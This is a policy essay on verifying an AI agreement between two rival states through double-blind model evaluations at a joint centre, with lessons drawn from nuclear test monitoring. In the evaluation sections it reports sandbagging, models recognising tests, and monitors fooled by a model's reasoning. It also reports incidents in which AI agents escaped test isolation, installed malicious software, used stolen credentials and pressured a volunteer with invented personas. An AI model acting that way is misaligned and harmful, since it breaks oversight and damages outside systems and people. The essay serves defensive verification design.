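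Most of these steps depend on mathematics that nobody has proved secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. According to the companies, the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute. Those standards are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics from the affected cryptography. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

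A new centre should therefore start with the post-quantum standards, since it has no old systems to replace. It should also prefer finished standards to candidates. In July 2026 researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

The two companies told the US government about the weaknesses first, so American officials may now know of flaws that their Chinese counterparts don't. China could also have made discoveries of its own. Each side therefore has a reason to distrust any algorithm the other recommends. To get around this, each side can pick a cipher, and the machine can encrypt every secret file with both, using independent keys, so that the file stays secret as long as either cipher remains unbroken. For fingerprints, the machine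 can record the results of two hash functions, so that a cheat would need a substitute file that matches both.

Encryption needs a larger safety margin than fingerprints and signatures, because a rival that copies an encrypted drive today can keep it until someone breaks the cipher, and changing algorithms afterwards won't protect that copy. Fingerprints and signatures are easier to renew. If a hash function begins to look weak, both sides can fingerprint the archive again with a better one while they still trust the old fingerprints.

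For the most sensitive files, the centre could avoid this risk altogether by using a one-time pad. The state combines its model with a random key of the same length, using ⊕, and never uses that key again. No advance in mathematics would then let anyone recover the model from the result alone. One-time pads are rarely practical on the internet, because the two ends must first share a key as long as the message. But couriers carry everything to the centre anyway, and a one-terabyte key fits on a second drive. The state would send the two drives by separate routes and guard both, since anyone who obtains the pair can recover the model. It would still need the fingerprints, because a one-time pad doesn't reveal whether someone has altered the file.

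Cameras, electronic seals and sensors that sign their data need replaceable algorithms as well. A radiation sensor that the IAEA installed in the late 1980s was still in use when the agency published its guide in 2014, and few signing algorithms stay secure for that long. If the algorithm is fixed inside a sealed device, the two sides have to open the device to replace the algorithm and then certify the device again.

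## Running an AI evaluation step by step

Once both sides have certified a machine and put it under guard, they can test a model on it. Suppose State A wants to release a new model, and its agreement with State B allows this only if the model's ability to plan a biological attack is below an agreed level. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name the main difficulties in such a test: testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and making the test effective. They are least hopeful about the last, because the science of evaluation is young and evaluators may be unable to measure many important properties even if engineers solve the security problems.

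### Agreeing the measure

A and B first have to agree on a number that defines "too dangerous". Say B's experts write 500 secret tasks, and both governments consider a model dangerous if it can solve 20 per cent of tasks of this kind. Such a model would solve 100 of the 500 on average, but it could easily score a little lower by luck. If a model had to solve fewer than 100 tasks to pass, this one would pass about half the time. If the limit were 85, it would pass about one time in 20. The stricter limit has a disadvantage for A, since a model with a true success rate of 15 per cent, which the agreement permits, would fail about one time in ten. Adding tasks makes both kinds of error less likely.

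These odds hold for a single submission. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a leading developer that tested 27 private variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. If A could submit 27 equally dangerous variants, each with a one in 20 chance of passing a fresh set of tasks, there would be a 75 per cent chance that at least one passed. The agreement should therefore cap the number of submissions and count every test that A starts, including those it abandons.

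The number of attempts at each task matters just as much. A model that solves a task on 5 per cent of attempts has a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Which figure is relevant depends on the kind of user the evaluators are worried about. Extra attempts help a user who can recognise a good answer, because they can keep asking until they get one, but do little for a user who can't.

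Before going further, each side could write down the verdict it would give on a dozen invented sets of results. If they disagree about any of them, they still have more to negotiate.

### Submitting the model

A has to submit the model's weights, the code that runs it, its standing instructions and any tools it will have. Deciding whether to include the safety filters is harder. If A plans to publish the weights, users can remove the filters, so B should test without them. If A will run the model only on its own servers, the filters offer some protection, and B could test with them to learn what a customer could do with the model, then without them to learn what someone who stole it could do.

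A submits its commitment to all these files before B loads any tests. A also supplies a mock model, which accepts the same inputs as the real model and returns invented outputs, so that B can write its test program without access to the real model. If A later asks to replace a file, the request should count as a new submission.

### Checking that the tested model is the released one

Scher and Thiergart suggest running the same code and weights inside protected hardware during the test and in service. A fingerprint can show that the files match, but it changes if anyone alters a single weight, and developers update their models often. Retesting every update in full would be slow, but exempting small updates would be risky because a little extra training can bring back an ability the developer had suppressed. The best compromise is probably a short test for small updates and a full one for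 large updates, provided the agreement defines "small" by the amount of training rather than the developer's description.

After the release, B can rerun a random sample of A's recorded answers to see whether the approved model produced them. If a fraction *p* of the answers came from another model, B will detect the violation in *n* checks with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of answers from another model | Chance that 300 checks catch it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
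|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 25.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3.0% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, B needs about 3/*p* checks. The formula also applies to false alarms. If the rerun wrongly reports a mismatch for one honest record in 1,000, a round of 300 checks has a 26 per cent chance of raising at least one.

If A wanted to cheat, it would do best to reserve the stronger, undeclared model for a few important users, such as a military laboratory, whose answers are a tiny share of the total. B should therefore sample by user as well as by answer. If a user gets every answer from the undeclared model, checking any one of those answers is enough to reveal it, as long as A has recorded them all.

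### Loading the secret tests

Evaluators usually test someone else's model by sending it questions over a network, which reveals the questions to the model's owner. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that current arrangements protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly. Contracts and promises not to keep logs help, but questions also leak by accident. Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models were trained on leaked test data.

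Leaked questions raise scores on an ordinary benchmark, but a developer facing a danger test wants a low score, so it would use the leak to train the model to fail. B can look for this by mixing old and new tasks. Suppose a model solves 10 per cent of 250 old tasks and 20 per cent of 250 new tasks of the same difficulty. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 tests, so B should stop trusting the old tasks.

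A also faces a risk from tests it can't read. B might include questions meant to reveal how A trained the model, or tasks so easy that any model would be judged to break the agreement. A could ask to open 50 of the 550 tasks, chosen at random, leaving 500 for the test. If one task in 20 were improper, A would have a more than 90% chance of finding at least one. But this would show A 50 questions about biological weapons, so B may insist that someone else open them.

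### Trials with both the model and the tests hidden

OpenMined first rehearsed a test of this kind in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins for the secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and computing the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

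In August 2026 Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced trials with real secrets on both sides. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on checking AI, tested it with prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate trial with its own secret prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

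1. One party rents a machine with confidential computing, in this case one with an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. That party can switch the machine off but has no other privilege.
2. Each party asks the machine for a signed fingerprint of all the software it is running and compares this with the value it expects.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the tests.
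4. Each party uploads its real files through an encrypted channel. It may black out parts of its code, but only if a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use nothing except functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. The machine runs the code once both parties have approved it, and sends the result to whichever of them they have chosen.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

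This is the best evidence so far that two organisations can run a test while hiding their real secrets from each other, but it is much weaker evidence for rival states. The protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chipmaker don't collude against the user, and here the cloud provider also owned the model. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the machine was running. Some of Gemini's code also stayed closed, because rewriting it with open functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI couldn't check everything that handled its prompts. AVERI knowingly accepted this gap, but State B should not, since State A could use it to copy the tests.

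AVERI's staff also decrypted and graded the model's answers, so they learned far more than whether it passed or failed. Trask and colleagues publish no scores. Their trial used a single chip, and they expect larger models to need many protected chips linked together, which creates more places for data to leak.

They estimate that the confidential chip reduces speed by under 5 per cent, and name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Two governments' security services would probably review code much more slowly than these partners did. The governments could save time by approving one test program and reusing it, changing only the model and the tasks.

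### Drawing out the model's full ability

A high score proves that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. Getting a model's best performance is called elicitation, and simple mistakes can spoil it. In a British test in July 2026, a faulty prompt led AI agents (models that use tools to act over many steps) to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. In a test for dangerous abilities, a fault like this would give A an undeserved pass. B can guard against it by running a public model of known ability through the same set-up. If that model usually solves 30 per cent of the tasks and now solves 10 per cent, the set-up is at fault.

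Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, is harder to catch. A developer can train a model to answer badly on one subject unless the question contains a password, or a model may hold back without anyone asking it to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of them to sandbag, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Better prompts did not reliably restore the hidden ability, but further training did, even with a single correct demonstration of the task.

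The training sometimes also improved models that hadn't been set up to underperform, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that A cheated. This hardly affects the verdict, because B needs to know whether the model can do the dangerous work after a modest effort, whatever the reason it didn't at first.

B can also compare related scores. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists tests for unexplained gains in ability as a way to detect banned research. An unexplained weakness may be just as revealing. If a model does very well in university biology and chemistry but fails every task on pathogens, its developer probably caused the weakness deliberately. The developer may have had an innocent reason, since developers also remove dangerous knowledge to make models safer, but B would then want to see whether further training restores that knowledge.

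Many models can also tell when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell tests from records of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Anthropic ran into the same problem in September 2026, when it tested whether newer Claude models would repeat an earlier model's attack on outside systems. The newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, always after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were correct, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result meant for the real world. The earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

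Results like these make promises about behaviour hard to verify. A test of whether a model "will not help" with a weapon is only reliable if the model acts the same way in the test as in use. A rule that the model "cannot help", even after training, is easier to test because B can keep trying to make it succeed.

How hard B may try is a matter for negotiation. The two sides could allow:

- *Prompts only.* This is quick and exposes little, but it would miss most deliberate sandbagging.
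- *Prompts and tools.* B could give the model a calculator, a place to run code and an offline library of scientific papers. This is closer to what a real user would have.
- *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small set of examples. This is the best defence against sandbagging, but A can object that B's examples might teach the model something it never knew.

A's objection is reasonable, and B can check it by giving the same training to a weaker public model. If that model also crosses the threshold, the examples taught the ability, and B has learned little about A's model. The limit on training should reflect what a real misuser could do. If A publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so B should be allowed a generous amount of training. If A keeps the weights and offers no fine-tuning, less training would be enough, though A would then be relying on its security to prevent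 theft of the weights.

B should also record how the model's score changes as B puts more effort into raising it. If the last doubling of effort still raised the score by several points, B stopped testing before reaching the model's limit.

### Keeping the model inside

Tools can also let a model escape its test environment. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first review had missed.

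In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had noticed. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database. The two victims that Anthropic initially reached had not detected anything.

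The British institute, AISI, had deliberately connected its test to the internet to see what the models could really do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public project, but the volunteer refused. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

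A joint centre could prevent most of this by having no outside connection to misconfigure. Before every run, a technician from each side should still test the isolation by trying to reach an outside address from inside, because two organisations running one system can each assume that the other has blocked a connection. Offline tests are less realistic, since they can't show everything a model could do on the open internet. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that laboratories and security companies are now reconsidering how they test. Running offline limits hacking tests more than biology tests, which lose little, but two rivals have every reason to accept that limit and use a simulated network for hacking tests.

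The secrecy of a double-blind test makes supervision harder. Anthropic and AISI could read everything their models had done, whereas in a joint centre A cannot see B's tasks and B cannot see A's model. An automatic monitor inside the closed room could watch the run and stop it. It should judge the model's actions and not rely on its explanations. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

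If a model escaped, its victims could easily mistake the accident for an attack by one of the governments. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The centre should be required to warn both capitals at once, perhaps through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September. National law may not require this. A bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers report certain serious events only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

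Liability would be hard to divide by fault. In the British case, Anthropic and OpenAI had made the models, and the institute had switched off their filters, opened the connection and in some runs given them a faulty prompt. In a joint centre, A would supply the model, B would supply the tasks, and both would provide the building. A waiver of claims between the two governments would not compensate a hospital harmed in a third country. It would be simpler for both to pay into a fund that compensates outsiders straight away, and to argue about their shares later. Without such a fund, each would have a reason to delay payment until the other admitted fault.

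### Scoring the answers

A program can mark multiple-choice answers without anyone reading them, but tests of the most dangerous abilities, such as correcting a failed experiment, need longer answers. Human experts can judge these best, but they would learn both sides' secrets. An AI model could instead do the marking inside the closed room. Scher and Thiergart think that a mutually trusted AI system could one day check complex properties without revealing the data, if the technology progresses favourably. The marking model would need the same scrutiny as the rest of the software, because a hidden bias toward one side could change the verdict.

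Marking errors matter most when a model's score is near the threshold. If a marker rejects one correct answer in ten, a model that solves 20 per cent of the tasks appears to solve 18 per cent. The two sides can measure the marker's error rate by mixing in 100 answers whose correct marks they have already agreed on. If the marker gets too many of these wrong, they can throw out the whole round.

The marker also has to separate refusals from failures. A model that refuses 200 tasks may still be able to do them, and counting those refusals as failures would give A credit for a safeguard that users might get around. If refusals exceed an agreed number, B should repeat the tasks with a version trained not to refuse.

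### Releasing the result

A pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information. The separate results of 10,000 tasks carry up to 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, which is enough for 39 encryption keys of 256 bits or about 200 words of English, such as a short description of a training method. B could exploit this with a dishonest test program that marks task 1 as a pass if the first bit of a secret in A's files is 1, marks task 2 according to the second bit, and so on.

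Honest results carry less information because they are partly predictable. If the model solves a fraction *p* of the tasks, each result carries on average −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits. If *p* is 15 per cent, this is 0.61 bits per task, or about 6,100 bits for all 10,000 tasks. B would still learn exactly which tasks A's model can solve.

The sides could also release the total score. A score from 0 to 10,000 holds at most 13.3 bits of information, and rounding it to the nearest five percentage points reduces that maximum to 4.4. A rounded score is a good compromise if both sides want to know how close the model came to the limit.

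Repeated verdicts could reveal the exact score. If B could rerun the marking with a different pass mark each time, 14 verdicts would be enough to find a score out of 10,000, because each would halve the remaining range. The program should therefore accept only the pass mark in the agreement and stop after one verdict. An output file even one byte longer than agreed should stay in the room. The detailed results can stay in double-encrypted storage in case either side contests the score.

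### Deleting everything, and testing again

In the 2024 pilot, the machine shut down and removed whatever remained as soon as it had sent the result. A joint centre has more to delete, starting with any copy of the model that B has fine-tuned, which may be more dangerous than the one A submitted. It should also wipe the machines between runs of the same test. In the British incident, one agent left public messages with instructions for other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used them. Nothing should leave the building until the custodians have accounted for every copy of the model listed in the inventory.

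A passing result also becomes less reliable over time. The weights stay the same, but users find better prompts and connect the model to better tools, so a model that solved 14 per cent of the tasks on the day of the test might solve 20 per cent a year later. AISI admits that its own planning also fell out of date, because it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

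For a model that A runs on its own servers, the approval could expire after six months, or sooner if someone publishes a much better technique. A would then bring back the same file, use the original commitment to prove that it had not changed, and have the model tested on new tasks. If the model failed, A would have to withdraw it.

A can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, so the first test would have to allow for every improvement that users might make later, which nobody knows how to estimate. The two sides could set a much lower maximum score for published models, or delay publication until the model has run on A's servers for a year. If users reported successes during that year that the test had suggested were impossible, A could still keep the weights private.

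## Deciding who sees the data and who judges it

A finished test produces a verdict, a custody log and some encrypted transcripts. The two governments have to agree who may read each of them and who decides what they mean. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna has dealt with the same two problems in monitoring nuclear explosions for more than 25 years. It gives member states nearly all its data and leaves any accusations to them.

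### A treaty that is not in force

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size, in September 1996. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, which have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed. Russia, the ninth, revoked its ratification in 2023. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told Kommersant that Russian experts still joined the organisation's exercise in Namibia in November 2026.

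Until the treaty takes effect, the organisation operates provisionally. It can collect and distribute data, but nobody can demand an inspection of a suspicious site.

The full network will have 337 facilities: 170 seismic stations, 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that listen for very low-frequency sound, 11 that listen for sound in the oceans, and 16 laboratories. By February 2026 the organisation had certified 307 of them, according to Floyd (2026). A certified station can still stop sending data. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna told an earlier CTBTO meeting that it was worried about a sudden drop in data from the ocean stations and a downward trend at the seismic ones. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that funding problems threatened the monitoring,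 and SWP noted that the United States had not yet paid its contribution for the year.

### One record from Kazakhstan

On 22 June 2020, a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan recorded a faint signal from western China. Kazakhstan owns and operates the station, as the treaty requires of every host. The organisation pays the running costs and may send staff to check the equipment. The station signs its data digitally before sending them to Vienna. Makanchi is one of 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously. The 120 auxiliary stations send data when the organisation's International Data Centre requests them.

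At the data centre, software matches signals from different stations and works out where and when each event happened. It produces three lists, each more complete than the last as late data arrive. CTBTO gives six hours for the third list in one description and 12 in another. Analysts then check the third list against the raw recordings and publish a reviewed bulletin, usually four to six days after the event. The target is two days once the treaty is in force.

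Another program screens out reviewed events that look natural or non-nuclear, such as an earthquake far below any possible borehole. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, who work at the data centre, report that it screens out 32 per cent of events. It doesn't consider another 35 per cent because their magnitude is below 3.5, and it has too little data on 19 per cent. The other 14 per cent stay on the list. The centre has reviewed about 760,000 events in 25 years, so that share amounts to more than 4,000 a year, nearly all of them harmless. Screening saves governments a lot of work, but it can't identify a nuclear test.

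The signal at Makanchi had a magnitude of 2.75, too small for the program to consider. National data centres could still study it, because they receive the raw recordings as well as the bulletins. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on the day of the signal. An American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time and magnitude in a public talk, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. SWP finds the accusation plausible. The station recorded two pulses 12 seconds apart, which could be a bomb exploding in a cavern, followed by the cavern's collapse. A cavern muffles an explosion, so a test that appeared to yield 10 tonnes of TNT could have yielded 200 to 400.

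China's ambassador in Vienna responded by quoting the CTBTO, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) had said that the network detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. Eleven days later he added that the network had detected two very small events, and that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

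The coordinates he gave for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. That distance would rule out a collapsing cavern if the coordinates were exact, but the locations of such weak signals can be far off. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, points out that both locations are more than 100 kilometres from the edge of the Chinese test site, while SWP puts the source beneath the site. Yeaw would not say whether Washington had other intelligence, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that the accusation remains unconfirmed. Still, the two governments were arguing about the same recording, and neither could plausibly accuse the other of inventing it.

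### The rules that make sharing acceptable

CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) gives every member, whatever its wealth or technical ability, equal and timely access to all stored data, including the raw recordings. A government that distrusts the analysts in Vienna can therefore ask for their methods and repeat their work.

A state can also have its own analysis run at the data centre, which will apply the state's screening criteria to the bulletins free of charge or install software the state supplies. The output counts as that state's product, so that it isn't mistaken for the organisation's view. If a state asks the centre's experts to help identify the source of an event, all other members may see the result. This makes it hard for one government to use the centre's staff to build a secret case against another.

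The limits on sharing the data are fairly loose. Members must keep confidential anything the organisation gives them in confidence and may use it only in connection with the treaty. The organisation must protect what it learns about civil and military sites. But the treaty does not restrict the exchange of data for science, and American officials could discuss a station's record in public.

The rule that probably matters most to rivals is that the centre describes events but leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the member states. A state that joins therefore never has to accept a technician's verdict that it has cheated. Each state can combine the shared data with its own intelligence, which it doesn't have to show anyone.

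All this is easier because seismic data reveal few secrets, although data from air samplers can reveal more. A seismometer in Kazakhstan mostly records earthquakes, and China loses little when the United States sees those records.

### Six announced tests

North Korea tested nuclear weapons from 2006 to 2017, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international doctors' group. North Korea announced six tests, and Floyd says the network detected all of them. The country has not signed the treaty and had no obligations to the organisation, so the signals came from stations in other countries. These detections were a success for the network because any member could examine the data without relying on American or South Korean intelligence.

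But this was an easy test of the system, because North Korea wanted to be believed and nobody had to settle a dispute about what had happened. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so six announced nuclear tests are little guide to how well it would identify a smaller one that a government tried to hide. The organisation also could not send inspectors to the test site.

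### Five silent stations

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and released radioactivity. Analysts linked it to a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days later the nearest Russian air-sampling stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data to Vienna. Bilibino and Zalesovo followed on 13 August, according to The Fiji Times. By then the outage had affected five of the seven Russian stations of this type, according to the Arms Control Association. (RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019) counts six stations in all.)

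Russia reported communication and network problems to the organisation. Arms Control Wonk's *the Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) questioned the coincidence, and experts quoted in Bushuev and Lasica's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019) said the outages were no accident. If each of seven stations were out of action a tenth of the time for unrelated reasons, the chance of finding at least five out at once would be about one in 5,700. Unrelated faults are therefore very unlikely, but a shared network fault, which is roughly what Russia reported, could silence several stations together.

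The timing counts against Russia. Lassina Zerbo, the organisation's head at the time, published a simulation in which the radioactive plume reached Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August and Zalesovo on 13 August, so all three stopped sending data at about the time they might have detected something. Bilibino fits this pattern less well, since it is in the far east of Siberia, outside the simulated area. The most likely explanation is that Russia switched off at least some of the stations, though nobody has proved it. Bilibino and a fifth station, Peleduy, were working again by 20 August.

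The organisation could not make Russia send the data. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that sending them was "entirely voluntary" and that the accident was outside the organisation's mandate, according to VOA. A CTBTO spokesperson told ABC News that he was right about data sharing. The organisation could ask what was wrong, offer technical help and share whatever it received. Zerbo wrote on 18 August that all data were available to member states.

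Russia's position would be weaker if the treaty were in force, because members would be obliged to provide data from their stations. But the remedy for a broken station would still be slow. The organisation could arrange a temporary replacement for up to a year if its Executive Council approved and the states directly affected agreed, so Russia could veto a substitute on its own soil. Russia could also point out that the treaty lets members protect secrets unrelated to nuclear tests, and the details of a missile engine might well qualify.

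China may also have withheld access, as Russia did. According to PISM (2026), a Polish institute, the American government reported in 2020 that China had blocked the organisation's access to seismic sensors.

If a sensor can record more than the agreement needs, its host has a reason to switch it off when it is most needed. The designers of an AI centre should therefore choose sensors that can collect little else, such as power meters that report only averages.

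### What an AI centre can share

An AI centre can't be as open with its raw data as the CTBTO, because that data would include State A's weights, State B's secret tests and the private conversations of A's customers. It would therefore lack the CTBTO's main safeguard, which lets a state that distrusts a result redo the analysis at home.

The parties can still check the method. If the centre publishes its test program with some harmless practice tasks, any government can run the program on a public model at home and see whether it gets the same score as the centre. The published fingerprints then show that the centre used the same program for the real test. B could also send its own marking program into the closed room, much as states can install software in Vienna. A would have to approve B's program first, and the program's output would have to count towards the limit on what B may learn.

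Suppose other countries have joined the agreement, including the one that hosts the centre. The parties could sort the centre's records into four classes.

| Class | Records | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open to all parties | Fingerprints of the model, the tests and the software; the test program and practice tasks; the verdict; a list of every test started; the times when any instrument was silent | They let outsiders check the procedure and contain no secrets |
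| A and B only | The rounded score; the custody log; power readings and camera footage; reports on equipment | They show what A's model can do, or how someone might break in |
| Held sealed | Transcripts; results for each task; the reasons for each mark | They exist only at the centre, and a challenge may depend on them |
| Deleted | The weights; copies that B has fine-tuned; B's tasks; A's customer records | The owner has the original, or someone can recreate the copy |

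Whether to seal or delete a file depends mainly on whether its owner could supply it again. A could do so with its model, so the centre can delete its copy, but the transcripts exist only at the centre and should be sealed. A fine-tuned model also exists only there, but it is too dangerous to keep, so the centre should delete it and seal the training examples and settings that the two sides would need to recreate it.

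Customer records need special care because the customers have not agreed to these checks. A's company should bring in only the records that B has picked, and the centre should delete them as soon as it has compared the answers. It can keep the fingerprints to show which records it examined.

The parties should assign every record to a class before the first test. If they wait, each will want to open the records that help its case. Moving a record to a more open class, or deleting it early, should require both signatures. Sealed transcripts should also be destroyed on a fixed date, perhaps a few months after the approval expires, because someone may eventually break the encryption.

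Three release rules would help as well:

- A and B receive every result at the same moment, so that neither can announce its version first.
- If B asks the centre's staff for extra analysis, A gets the same output.
- Either side may publish the verdict, but only in full, with its error rates. China could quote the organisation's first statement in 2026 to great effect because it was so brief.

The other members would be in a weaker position than small states are in Vienna. They would see a verdict and a set of fingerprints, and would have to trust that A and B had not colluded. Rivals have good reasons to expose each other, so a verdict that both accept is fairly strong evidence. But two leading AI powers might share an interest in lenient tests. The other members could ask for the right to send an observer or choose some of the practice tasks.

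### Who draws the conclusion

Unlike the CTBTO's staff, IAEA staff draw a conclusion each year about each country they inspect, and the agency's head reports serious problems to a board of 35 states. The board can declare a country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in September 2026.

A finding from an international body helps countries that have no experts of their own, and the accused country can't dismiss it as a rival's propaganda. But it can draw the inspectors into the conflict. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing. Israel had surely planned the attack long before the vote, but Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for it and suspended cooperation within three weeks.

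The CTBTO mostly avoids this by leaving the judging to states, but it can't stay out of arguments altogether. When journalists asked about an American general's remarks in May 2019, it replied in its *Media statement by the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (2019) that the network "has not detected any unusual event". In 2026, China treated a similar sentence as an acquittal, although the network can't reliably identify explosions below 500 tonnes. If governments will quote a centre as a judge anyway, its founders should agree in advance on the wording of its statements.

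The CTBTO can leave all the conclusions to states because each state can look at the recordings. That would not work for AI, because B can't read A's transcripts, so the centre has to draw at least the first conclusion. The safest way to do this is by arithmetic. A program that both sides have approved compares the score with the pass mark and reports a pass, a fail or no valid result. For the 500-task test described earlier, the published verdict might read: "Passed, with fewer than 85 tasks solved. A model at the danger level would pass this test about one time in 20." Because the verdict includes this error rate, nobody could honestly present it as proof that the model is safe.

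The staff would add only facts about the procedure, such as a broken seal or a machine that restarted during the test. The governments would decide whether A had trained its model to fail on purpose, or whether a mismatch in the records amounted to a breach. These judgements depend on motive and often on secret intelligence, and a team split evenly between the two countries is unlikely to agree that either government has cheated.

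The more of an agreement the two sides can check by arithmetic, the less they have to rely on such judgements. Shih and colleagues examine how to turn aims for governing AI into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, the two sides can check the claim "the model solves fewer than 85 of these 500 tasks" by counting, but they would have to judge whether "the developer acted responsibly".

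If many states joined, they could set up a board like the IAEA's to decide the harder questions by vote. The CTBTO's treaty provides for a similar council of 51 states, which will decide substantive matters by a two-thirds majority once the treaty is in force. Two states can't outvote each other, so a centre that belongs only to the United States and China would have to operate without a final judge or let a third country appoint one.

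## Handling alarms, faults and disputes

In March 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over an X-ray machine, and no higher authority could settle the dispute. The machine, CargoScan, stood at the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant, where American inspectors were stationed under the 1987 missile treaty. It could measure a missile's second stage inside a closed railcar, allowing inspectors to determine whether the missile was a permitted SS-25 or a banned SS-20. Three missiles left the plant unscanned during the dispute.

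### Nine days at Votkinsk

The treaty entered into force in June 1988, but engineers did not finish installing CargoScan until January 1990. In *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015), Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls that opponents of the treaty in Washington cited the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace.

In February the Americans declared the machine ready, but Soviet officials disagreed. According to Harahan, they raised concerns about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Lifflander adds that they worried about how X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what the images might reveal about its design. The American commander, Roy Peterson, answered that the treaty and a memorandum signed in December already authorised the machine and its procedures. The Americans had a right to scan, but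 Soviet officials could delay it because they had to approve the equipment and procedures first.

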